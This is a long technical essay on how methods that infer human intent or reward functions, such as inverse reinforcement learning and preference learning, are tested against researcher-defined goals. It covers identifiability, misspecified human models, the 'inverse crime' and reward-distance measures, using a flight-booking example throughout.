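# Testing intent inference when the researcher defines the true intent

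## How intent inference is scored, and who supplies the true intent

Intent inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, say or choose. Booking sites, household robots and chatbots all rely on it because people seldom spell out everything they want. To test a method, researchers compare the intent it infers with the person's true intent. They can't observe the true intent directly, so they usually supply it themselves by programming it, assigning it to a participant, writing it into a script or asking an annotator for it.

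Suppose a traveller opens a booking site and finds two flights, one leaving at 10:00 for $180 and the other at 6:30 for $260. She books the first. She may have chosen it for the price or for the departure time, and a recording of the booking fits either motive. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) mention almost the same case in *Small Models, Big Results* to explain why their task is hard. They want a model to take a sequence of screenshots and taps and write a sentence stating what the user was after.

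### Three ways to infer why she booked it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of the traveller's bookings and the flights she passed over, and infers a reward function, which is a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much she wants it. For flights, the rule could be a weighted sum that subtracts points for every dollar and every hour of lost sleep, and the method searches for weights that make her record look sensible. Her one booking cannot determine the weights, because the cheaper flight also left at the better hour. Several bookings might, if the cheap flight was the early one on some days. Economists use much the same method, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently arrived at similar equations. The largest published real-world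 use of IRL they know of is a model of route preferences that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips.

In preference learning, the system asks the traveller to choose between two options, whereas in IRL it observes what she does. The output is again a reward function. Because the system picks the questions, it can make the two motives conflict. If it offers her $150 at 6:30 or $240 at 10:00, her answer is evidence about which matters more to her. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and video games, and fitted a reward function to their choices. The raters could recognise the better attempt at a backflip without knowing how to make a simulated robot do one. Chatbot developers use the same method with pairs of answers.

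In assistance, the system has to help while it is still finding out what the person wants. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define this as a two-player game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The inputs are the traveller's actions, including her reactions to what the helper does. The output is a course of action based on a running estimate of her goal. A booking helper might hold the 10:00 seat, show her two flights and see which one she opens, or ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who knows a robot is learning from her can sometimes do better by accepting a little less reward on one action to teach it. A helper that assumes she always picks the option she likes best can then misread her.

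### From wants to choices

All of these methods need a human model, an assumed rule by which a person's intent produces their choices. The standard one, for a choice between options A and B, is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward function's values for the two options, and b sets how closely the person's choices follow them. Suppose the traveller cares only about price and loses one point for every $100. The $150 flight then scores 0.9 points higher than the $240 flight. If b is 0, she picks at random. If b is 1, she takes the cheaper flight about 71% of the time, and if b is 3, about 94%. Machine learning researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model, and in psychology and economics it is a case of the Luce–Shepard choice rule.

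b can be interpreted in more than one way. It could measure how careful the traveller is. Rawat and Rust give another interpretation, in which the person sees things that the observer does not, so someone who chooses with perfect consistency can look random from outside. For example, the traveller may have passed over a cheap flight because her sister was on the other one. Her choices also cannot separate b from r, because doubling every reward and halving b leaves every prediction the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) mostly leave b out for this reason in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The formula also fits people badly when the gap in reward is very wide, since it implies that nobody makes mistakes once the gap is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however wide the gap.

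When the data are clips of behaviour, the researcher must also decide what r adds up. Most work sums the rewards within the clip. Knox and colleagues object to this with an example of two cars, one speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit and the other escaping a crash with a scrape. The sum favours the first car, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. Their own human model assumes that people judge how good the driving decisions were, and it predicted their human subjects' choices better. For these two cars, the models predict opposite answers from the same reward function, so a system with the wrong human model can infer the wrong intent from good data.

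### Why a score needs a reference intent

Suppose a system concludes that the traveller cared about price. To score that conclusion, a researcher must compare it with a reference intent, which is the reward function, task text, label or report that a study treats as the true intent. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. If researchers know the reward function that generates the preferences, they can measure how much of that reward the trained system earns, but otherwise they can only have someone look at the result and judge it. Christiano and colleagues add that the second situation is the one in which their method would be of practical use.

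The traveller herself is an imperfect source for the true intent. Her bookings aren't enough to identify it, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour unless the researcher already has the right human model, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out. The researcher could ask her, but her answer is also a measurement that can be wrong. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape a system. She may not even have a fixed preference to report, since preferences drift and depend on how someone frames the question, as Lambert warns in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

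Researchers can avoid these problems by defining the intent themselves. In the set-up that Knox and colleagues describe, the researchers' reward function generates the preferences whenever no human supplies them. The researchers hide this function from the system while it learns, then use it as the standard for evaluation. Convenience is another reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates its preference labels "to avoid collecting preferences from real humans".

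Even when the reference intent is exact, researchers must choose how to score the inference. One common score is regret, the value lost, as measured by the reference intent, when a system acts on the inferred intent instead. For example, the traveller loses a point per $100 spent and cares about nothing else. A system that wrongly believes she hates early starts will book her the $240 flight instead of the $150 one, for a regret of 0.9. With the original pair of flights, the same system books the $180 one, and the regret is zero even though its belief is just as wrong. Low regret therefore shows only that the inference was good enough for the choices in the test.

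Other scores directly measure the distance between the inferred rewards and the true ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed regret and two such distances for 500 randomly drawn reward functions, and found that the three measures agreed poorly. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when several measures rise and fall together, was 0.47. The same way of teaching the robot did best on all three measures, so the choice of score did not affect the conclusion in that experiment, but it could easily do so where the methods perform more similarly.

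### Sorting the tests

The meaning of a study's score depends mostly on whose goal the system had to infer and what the researchers compared the inference with. The table gives one type of study for each common pairing. Dashes mark pairings that make little sense or are rare.

| Whose goal | Reward function | Task text | Third-party label | Person's report | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
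| A program's | Synthetic labeller answers comparison questions | – | – | – | – |
| Assigned goal | Participant receives weights for price, airline and so on | Participant receives a written errand | Annotators watch the errand and write down its goal | Participant rates whether the helper understood | – |
| Simulated user's script | Model plays a traveller; every option has a preset score | Model plays a customer whose written goal fixes the correct outcome | – | – | – |
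| Own goal | – | – | Annotators state what a real user wanted | User judges what the system inferred | Researchers compare a prediction with the user's next choices |

A synthetic labeller is a program that answers preference questions by consulting a reward function known to the researcher. Christiano and colleagues used one alongside their human raters, and researchers still do this. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the labeller follows the true reward function, and the researchers set how decisive the labeller is by rescaling that function so that the average preference probability is 0.9.

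When goals are assigned, a person takes part in the test, but the researcher still supplies the goal. The study closest to the running example is *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), which uses a flight-booking game called FlightPref. The researchers drew random weights for eight flight features, such as carrier and price, and gave them to a paid participant, who then had to describe the flight she wanted to a partner. The system estimated the weights from those descriptions. Lin and colleagues then generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the estimate picked the flight that the true weights ranked first. Their best model did so 59.1% of the time, compared with one third for guessing. The participants chose their own words, but their preferences in the game were assigned, and the paper leaves people's real preferences to future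 work.

Cohen and colleagues score the model's sentence against a written description of the task. They break both into single facts (the flight is to Los Angeles, the flight is on Friday) and count the matches. One of their sources is Mind2Web, a public collection of 2,350 recordings of people carrying out errands on websites, each with the description that the person received. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), participants built a house in a version of the game Minecraft from a plan that the helper could not see. Afterwards they rated the helper, including on whether it had understood their intentions, which in this study came from the researchers' plan.

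Tests with simulated users also do without a human participant. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as changing a flight, and a program checks whether the airline's database ends up in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran the same tasks with people, but those people also played scripted customers, with tasks such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The scripts in a successor, τ²-bench, give a reason for calling and list what the customer knows and does not know, and some prescribe the customer's manner, according to *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026). In *UserBench*, by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), the simulated user hints at preferences instead of stating them. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight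 says only that her schedule is always packed. What is in effect a small reward function scores the agent, with 1 point for the best option, 0.8 for any other that satisfies every preference and nothing for the rest.

Only the last row concerns goals that people had before any researcher was involved. ChatGPT has gathered data of this kind by showing users two answers to their own question and letting them choose. Lambert lists it as an open question whether labels from paid workers transfer to such users. The row's first two cells are empty because nobody set the traveller a task or has a record of her reward function. All the exact references are for goals that a researcher wrote, so a high score in the upper rows is evidence about researcher-written goals. Applying that evidence to the last row requires a further argument that real goals resemble the written ones and that people act on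 them in the same way.

### Reliability and validity

If two annotators watch the recording of the traveller's booking and both write that she wanted "the cheapest flight", their labels have perfect reliability, which means that repeated measurements, or different judges, agree. But if she wanted to sleep past six and barely glanced at the fares, the labels lack validity, which means that they don't capture what they are supposed to capture. The agreement is unsurprising because both annotators saw the same screen, which showed the prices but not when she wanted to wake up. A third annotator would probably write the same thing.

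Poor agreement between annotators counts against a label, since two annotators who name different sole motives cannot both be right, but good agreement does not show that the label is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the rate at which people's descriptions of the same recording match may serve as a practical upper bound on performance. That rate is better read as a bound on how well a system can match annotators. A system that discovered the traveller's real reason would lose marks if that reason differed from the annotators' label, "the cheapest flight".

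A label can also be correct but make a poor test. Cohen and colleagues describe a participant who was asked to delete all emails from a certain sender, but the inbox contained none. The label correctly records the task, but nothing in the recording could reveal it, so a system that fails to infer it has made no mistake in reasoning.

Synthetic labellers avoid these problems. A noiseless one gives the same answer every time, and its answers are valid by construction as a measure of the reward function inside it, but this consistency doesn't show whether they are a valid measure of travellers. Goals assigned to human participants fall somewhere in between. The researcher knows exactly what the participant was told but not how she understood it, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who teach their subjects a reward function before asking for preferences, test them afterwards on whether they understood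 the task and were paying attention.

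## What theory says a recovery test can prove

In a recovery test, the researcher writes a reward function, has a program make choices according to it, and checks whether an inference method can infer the reward function from those choices. A pass shows that the method can do this when the choices come from the program's model of human decision-making, but not that people choose that way. It is hard to establish how people choose from their choices, because the same choices fit many combinations of wants and decision rules, including some with opposite wants.

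### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the traveller passes through an airport lounge on the way to her gate, and her discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so a point one step in the future is worth 0.9 points to her now. Take any reward function that explains her route, then add 90 points for entering the lounge and subtract 100 for leaving it one step later. When she enters, the two changes are together worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. Her best route stays the same, so we cannot tell from her behaviour whether the reward function includes the lounge points.

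Researchers call this reward shaping, or potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 100 in the lounge and 0 everywhere else. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that the additions cancel along any route, apart from one term that depends only on the starting point. The best route therefore stays the same, as it does when every reward is multiplied by the same positive number.

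If a person follows the standard choice rule exactly, and the researcher knows b, the discount factor and the odds of each action's outcomes, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choice probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' values, so raising every option's value equally does not change them. A researcher can get a single answer by adding a convention, such as that one particular action always earns zero, but the convention is not evidence about the person.

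Someone who always takes her best option reveals less about her preferences. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned the order A, C, B. The system serves her well while A is available, but otherwise gives her C, the option she likes least. Watching her choose when A is unavailable would show that she prefers B to C. More generally, a researcher can reduce this kind of ambiguity by combining observations from several environments.

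### Separating what someone wants from how badly she plans

Observing more of a person's behaviour stops helping once the researcher doubts that she chooses well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output that behaviour anyway. Even a record of what she would do in every situation therefore can't rule out any reward function.

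Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function, and some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. The traveller might want nothing and book flights by reflex, she might want, at every moment, exactly the action she is taking, or she might want the reverse of everything she does and always pick the worst option. Every explanation must contain at least enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and each of these adds only a line or two of code to a description of it.

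A sensible explanation would probably be longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this from examples and label it a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A faithful planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product.

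Their result about opposite wants does not depend on the conjecture. If the sensible reward function is negated and the planner negates it again, the behaviour is unchanged, and in any reasonable programming language the program is barely longer. So simplicity cannot distinguish a traveller who pursues her goals with some bias from one who wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

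To get further, a researcher has to assume something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and observation alone cannot supply it. Asking the traveller doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is another action, and it is evidence of what she wants only if the researcher assumes that she usually means what she says. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind, because people often agree when they judge each other's motives.

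### Two worked examples

The standard choice rule includes one such assumption, that b is positive. If a very long record shows the traveller picking flight A over flight B 73% of the time, the rule gives b(r(A) − r(B)) = 1, but the record doesn't determine b and r(A) − r(B) separately.

| Assumed b | Inferred r(A) − r(B) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers A by one point |
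| 0.5 | 2 | She prefers A by two points but chooses less carefully |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers B and tends to pick the flight she likes less |

All three rows predict 73% and fit the record perfectly. If the researcher had set b to 1 in the program, a recovery test would mark the first row correct and the others wrong. But the choices alone are no reason to prefer that row, and no program specifies b for a real traveller.

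Confusing the first two rows often makes no difference, since a helper would book A for the traveller either way. It matters when the helper has to weigh her preference against something her choices don't cover. If her companion prefers B by 1.5 points, a helper that adds up their points books B under the first row and A under the second. Wrongly inferring the third row is worse, because the helper then books B for a traveller who wants A.

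Suppose a traveller has no preference between A and B, which cost the same. She books A out of habit 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so she books A 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. Fitting the standard model with b = 1 gives a preference for A of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, when her true preference is zero. If she loses one point for every $100 she spends, a helper acting on this result would pay up to $85 extra to put her on A.

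Collecting more bookings makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise but no less wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves a general version of this. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model returns the version of the model closest to the observed preferences, even if people don't follow any version of it. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence, a standard way to express how far one set of probabilities is from another. IRL has the same problem because, when the assumed behaviour is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not equal the person's own, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025).

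For some purposes the error doesn't matter. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that the inferred reward must match a person's real intentions if the goal is to find out what she wants, but not if the goal is to copy her behaviour. The false preference predicts her next booking correctly as long as the two prices stay equal.

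Suppose the airline adds $85 to the price of A. The standard model predicts an even split. If the traveller follows the standard rule whenever habit doesn't decide, she picks A 58% of the time (40% + 0.6 × 30%). This mismatch should reveal that the model is wrong, unless the researcher lets b vary. The model can then fit both figures exactly, with b at about 0.62 and a preference for A of about 1.4 points, which is even further from the truth. A $500 surcharge would reveal the habit, because she would still book A about 40% of the time while the fitted model predicts about 10%. Economists use inferred preferences to make predictions like this. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated how Danish car buyers would respond to tax rates the country had little experience with.

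A recovery test that uses the standard rule throughout would never reveal the problem. The researcher gives the program no preference, the program picks A half the time, and the method correctly infers a difference of zero. The test would catch the error only if the researcher had thought to program habit into it.

### The inverse crime

In an inverse problem, researchers infer the hidden cause of a measurement, such as what lies underground from the echoes of a seismic wave. To run a recovery test on a method, they invent a patch of ground, simulate its echoes and check whether the method recovers the ground. They commit an "inverse crime" if they simulate the echoes with the same model that the method uses to interpret them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that such an inversion is trivial and asked for test data from a simulator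 with no connection to the method.

Current studies take modest steps to comply. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026) simulates one set of measurements on a grid of 1,000 cells and inverts them on a grid of 250. *AdjointFlow* (2026) trains on waves from one numerical scheme and tests on waves from less accurate ones. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on imaging electrical conductivity, treats the shared-model test as a natural first step, because a method that fails it probably has a bug. The next step is to simulate the data independently.

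Wirgin partly defends the inverse crime, which is using the same model to simulate data and to invert them. He tries to locate a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. The method returns the true position along with infinitely many false ones, spaced half a wavelength apart. The test therefore reveals an ambiguity and suggests repeating the measurement at a second frequency to resolve it. When he instead simulates data with a quadratic formula and inverts them with a linear one, he gets a single answer, which is wrong. A recovery test with a shared model can likewise help with intent inference by exposing faulty code and by showing where even a correct model of the human doesn't determine the reward function.

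Tests of intent inference differ in how far they commit the inverse crime, which is using the same model to generate the data and to interpret it. A test commits it in full when the labeller answers by the Bradley–Terry rule and the learner fits that same rule. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, commit it in part. Their method used the same environment and discount factor as the program that produced the demonstrations, but it assumed a noisy chooser, while the program always acted optimally. In one of their games, a walk across slippery ice, the optimal player reaches the goal in only about 82% of attempts. The error in the inferred reward never fell to zero in that game, however many demonstrations the method received, until Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed crossings from the data.

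Other tests avoid the inverse crime in the human model by giving the simulated person a bias that the learner doesn't know about, as in experiments on synthetic labellers with built-in errors. When real people make the choices, the researcher can't commit the crime in the human model, because nobody knows the rule that produced the data. Wirgin makes the same point about real physical measurements. But the preferences being tested can still match the form the learner assumes. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, the assigned preferences were weights on the same features that the system was estimating, so the game left out any other preference a participant might have, such as wanting to sit with her sister.

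The comparison with physics also makes intent inference look better than it is. A simulation on a finer grid still uses the same equations, which physicists have good reason to trust. Making a synthetic labeller noisier is a change of similar size, but researchers have no trusted equations for how people behave. Skalse and Abate write that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They also cite evidence that human data differs observably from data generated by the standard models.

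### How to measure recovery

Regret can also be measured over sequences of actions, where Snoswell and colleagues call it the inverse learning error. They find the best behaviour under the true reward function and under the inferred one, score both with the true function, and add up the gaps over all states. As with single bookings, a mistake that doesn't change behaviour in the test adds no regret, so the system that has learned A, then C, then B has zero regret until A runs out. Gleave and colleagues point out that regret can also be high when the inferred reward function is correct, because researchers usually have to train an agent on it and the training may go badly.

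Gleave and colleagues therefore proposed EPIC, a distance that compares two reward functions directly. Its first step removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Raising the potential of a state changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the shaping cancels. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

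For a single choice among flights, there is no shaping to remove, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the true and inferred rewards. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 and the inferred ones are 2, 0 and 1, then ρ and the distance are both 0.5, but the regret is zero because A ranks first in both lists. The distance is 0 if the inferred rewards are double the true ones, and 1 if they are the true ones with every sign reversed. The distance also depends on which situations the researcher averages over. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside the data they were trained on, where their values may be inaccurate.

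*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions that, like EPIC, ignore scale and shaping. They also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Suppose a flight has a 10% chance of cancellation. A reward function that gives 10 points for arriving and 0 for a cancellation averages 9 points, as does one that gives 9 points in either case. The two produce the same behaviour, so their STARC distance is 0. If the cancellation rate rose to 50%, the first would average 5 points and the second still 9. A STARC distance of 0 in one environment therefore may not hold in another.

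In return for this dependence, STARC gives stronger guarantees than EPIC. Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst regret possible in that environment, relative to the range of the true reward. EPIC sets only an upper limit, and on a form of regret that they consider less relevant. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are less exact when researchers have to estimate them from samples. In a simulated reaching task, the estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but their values were not meaningful on their own. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of about 0.90 when its real distance was 0, and the reversed reward had an estimated distance of 1.71.

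For the habitual traveller, none of the three measures depends on how strong the false preference is, although its strength determines how much of her money a helper would waste. She has no preference between A and B, so booking either one has zero regret. EPIC gives no result because correlation with a list of equal rewards is undefined. The version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1 gives 0.5 whether the false preference is 0.85 points, as here, or 0.01.

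All three also need the true reward function. Regret uses it to score both behaviours, and the two distances take it as an input. When Snoswell and colleagues moved from games to the recorded trips of taxis in Porto, they had no true reward, so they dropped the inverse learning error and instead measured how much of each driver's route the model predicted. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping reward functions learned by different methods, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be correct. Such agreement is evidence of reliability, but it can also come from a shared assumption. Ten methods that all assume the standard choice rule with b = 1 would agree that the habitual traveller prefers A by 0.85 points.

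### When the human model is slightly wrong

No human model is exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small model error can cause a large reward error, but that under certain assumptions the reward error stays small.

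In environments with continuous actions, such as steering, a small error in the assumed human model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any data set, any assumed model and any small margin of error, there is a possible person who stays within that margin of the model in every situation and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, but whose reward is inferred with a squared error more than half the largest that the set of reward functions allows. Hong and colleagues construct this person by having her depart from the model at exactly the actions in the data. They call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice.

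The good news is a bound. Let θ* stand for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Then, on average over data sets,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's)

The constant c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the reward parameters. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which Hong and colleagues explain with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to switch to vanilla. They admit that simple navigation problems can violate this condition. A bound of this form can also still allow a large error when the divergence is small. For the habitual traveller, the divergence is only about 0.08, while the squared error in the inferred preference is 0.72.

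Hong and colleagues then tested programs with known biases. Some underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, some cared too much about immediate rewards, and some had not finished learning the task. In each case the reward error grew gradually with the error in the human model. They also recorded 10 people playing a moon-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. Their human model was a mixture of near-optimal play and this imitation, and inference improved as they increased the share of imitation. Some improvement was to be expected, because adding imitation moves the model towards the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The more informative result is that they saw no sudden failure as they added it. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which the researchers had set.

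Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They ask whether a method that assumes one human model but receives data from another is guaranteed to return a reward function close to the true one, as measured by the STARC distance. An error in b does not affect this guarantee, which fits the first two rows of the table above. But if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the method cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, and two reward functions that far apart are almost unrelated.

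The lounge example shows how such a tiny error can matter. A method that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 cannot distinguish a reward function with the lounge points from one without them, and it may return either. If the traveller's real discount factor is 0.91, the points no longer cancel, because 90 − 0.91 × 100 = −1. If the lounge points are a hundred times larger, the total is −100. If the method returned the reward function with these larger points, a helper that planned with it and her real discount factor would send her on a long detour around a lounge she doesn't mind. Mistaken beliefs about what actions lead to have a similar effect, through rewards that differ only in how they divide points among outcomes.

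Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in observed behaviour can lead to very large errors under most standard models. This result is partly due to the measure they use. A traveller who picks A 51% of the time and one who picks it 49% of the time behave almost identically, but STARC places their reward functions as far apart as possible because it ignores how strong a preference is. With b = 1 and a point worth $100, mistaking one traveller for the other would cost either of them about $4.

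The two groups disagree mainly because they allow different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, and their experiments had only one unknown number, so there could be no hidden lounge points. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that the earlier work does not show how often log-concavity holds. Their own theorems cover the worst case over all possible reward functions, including strange ones that few learners would return. They accept that some of their negative results might not hold for a narrower set. In experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021, which Skalse and Abate cite in their longer paper, wrong human models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Better human models are therefore worth having, although nobody yet knows how good they must be when a person's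 wants have many parts.

Recent theory has also started to relax the assumption that a person's behaviour stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward function of someone who is still learning what to do, such as a traveller new to a booking site. It notes that earlier work on people who choose imperfectly treated their behaviour as fixed. The paper doesn't require the traveller to be nearly optimal, but it still has to make some weaker assumption about how she learns.

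Narrowing the set of reward functions can exclude the person's true reward function, and the workaround that Skalse and Abate describe works only if the set still contains it. A researcher who writes the true reward function can make sure the set includes it, but with a real traveller, the researcher has to guess which kinds of wants to include.

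## Experiments with programmed reward functions

In a recovery test, researchers choose a reward function, generate behaviour or labels from it, and hide it from the method that must infer it. They can score the inferred function directly, or use it to train a policy (a rule for choosing an action in every state) and measure how much reward the policy receives under the true function.

### Finding one rewarded square

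Ng and Russell ran an early test of this kind on a grid of 25 squares in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). According to Shaz-5's re-implementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, the agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right one, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the destination carries a reward. Given the agent's move from every square and the probabilities of where each move leads, the method must infer which squares the agent wants to reach.

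Let R be the list of rewards, one per square. Let P hold the odds of moving from each square to each other square under the agent's own moves, and Pₐ the odds if it took some other action a instead. The agent's moves are the best possible exactly when, for every a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each square, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that square onwards. The condition therefore requires each of the agent's moves to lead, on average, to squares at least as valuable as those any other move would lead to.

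Many reward functions satisfy this, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell choose the one that maximizes the total margin between the agent's moves and the next-best ones, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty pushes the reward of most squares to zero. In Shaz-5's version, the inferred function was close to the true one.

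The penalty favours reward functions with few nonzero values. This suited the experiment, since Ng and Russell had given their agent a single goal and so could be sure it had only one. A traveller who cares a little about price, departure time, legroom and food has many small rewards, and the same penalty would tend to set some of them to zero.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, solve the same problem on a 16×16 grid. The cosine similarity between the true and inferred rewards was 0.85, where 1 means that one is a positive multiple of the other and unrelated rewards score about 0. The best moves under the two reward functions matched on 94% of the 256 squares.

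Some researchers care only about how the learned policy behaves. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) accept that their method may never find the expert's reward function. But they prove that its policy earns nearly as much of that reward as the expert does, provided the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### People and a program answer the same questions

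In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels on eight simulated robot tasks that came with benchmark reward functions. They trained robots on 700 human comparisons and, separately, on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. The synthetic labeller always picked the clip with the higher total reward. Depending on the task, 700 human labels typically worked about as well as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On most of the seven Atari games they tried, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse.

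The comparison is rough because each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. One of the researchers supplied the human labels for two of the robot tasks because time was short.

On the Ant task, which involves a four-legged robot, training on human labels worked significantly better than training on synthetic ones. The benchmark's reward function included a bonus for staying upright, but the contractors were told to put staying upright first and to compare the robots' speed only if both were upright or neither was. Christiano and colleagues think this priority made the task easier to learn.

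So the contractors were judging by a different goal, rather than reporting the reference reward with noise, and pursuing that goal happened to earn more of the reference reward. If putting posture first had slowed the robot down, their answers would have looked like worse labels under the same score, even if they had followed their instructions perfectly. The score measures progress towards the benchmark's goal, not whether the robot did what the people judging it wanted.

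The contractors, too, followed a goal that the researchers had set. For the one-legged Hopper robot, for example, the instructions were to prefer movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. Christiano and colleagues also had to change the reference reward functions by removing a penalty on large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints, because a person watching a clip can't see torques. The change made the comparison fairer, but they needed it only because the benchmark's designers had never meant the reward functions to describe a viewer's preferences.

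### Simulating imperfect people

Later researchers kept the programmed reward function but made the labeller less perfect. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark with six simulated teachers that use the same reward function but differ in how they answer.

| Teacher | How it compares two clips | Human habit it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward | None |
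| Stochastic | Follows the standard choice rule | Wavering when the options are close |
| Myopic | Gives later moments in the clip more weight | Remembering the end best |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward | Refusing to choose between two bad options |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close | Not seeing a difference |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | Slips |

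The stochastic teacher errs more often when the options are closer in value, while the mistake teacher errs at the same rate on every question. For example, the traveller loses one point for every $100 she spends. With b = 1, a stochastic teacher with her preferences picks the more expensive flight 29% of the time when it costs $90 more, but less than 1% of the time when it costs $500 more. The mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. Errors like the mistake teacher's seriously harmed the performance of the learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested.

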